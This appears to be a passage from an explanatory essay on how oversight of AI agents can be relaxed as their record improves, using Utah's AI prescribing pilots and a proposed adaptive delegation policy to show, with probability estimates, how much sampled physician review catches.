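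The other main approach is to check an agent closely at first and less as its record improves. Utah is trying this in a pilot that began in October 2026, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

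If the AI makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 contain none, so 100 cases without a mistake tell the physician little. The chance that all 500 contain none is under 1%, but for a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 cases, it is 61%. These figures assume that the physician spots every mistake, and someone who has just approved 90 correct prescriptions in a row may miss one.

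Checking a sample of an AI's decisions is a good way to find recurring faults, but it protects few individual patients. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If the AI made the same mistake for 20 patients, a 10% sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them, but on average it would miss 18. Counting each class of drug separately is a sensible precaution, because a good record with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence about diabetes medicine.

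In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that complex or conflicting cases must go to a physician and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one. Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that under such plans human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

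That is true, and it matters most to the patient whose bad prescription falls outside the sample. But continuous review protects that patient only if the physician keeps reading carefully, which Anthropic's testers did not manage for even one session. A physician who checks ten prescriptions a week might catch a larger share of the mistakes in them than one who checks a thousand. The right of patients and pharmacists to call a physician may do more for patients outside the sample, since they can notice a problem that the AI missed.

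The case for widening an agent's authority also depends on its results, which a count of patients doesn't measure. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) proposes a policy that gives an AI's recommendation more weight as evidence of its reliability builds up, and less when the evidence worsens. If the AI recommends ordering 1,000 units of stock, the company's established method gives 600, and the AI's weight is 25%, the company orders 700. The weight depends mainly on outside checks and hardly at all on the AI's stated confidence, which seems wise given how often DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found models overconfident.

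In Dixon's simulations, this policy did better than five simpler ones when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that fell back quickly on the established method did best. The simulations scored every policy on the objective that Dixon's was designed to maximize, which gave it an advantage. Averaging also works only for quantities, such as an order of 700 units. A physician can't issue a quarter of a prescription, so decisions like those in Utah require adjusting the share of cases that a person checks instead. That share could rise again after a run of mistakes, or when the company changes the model that had the good record.
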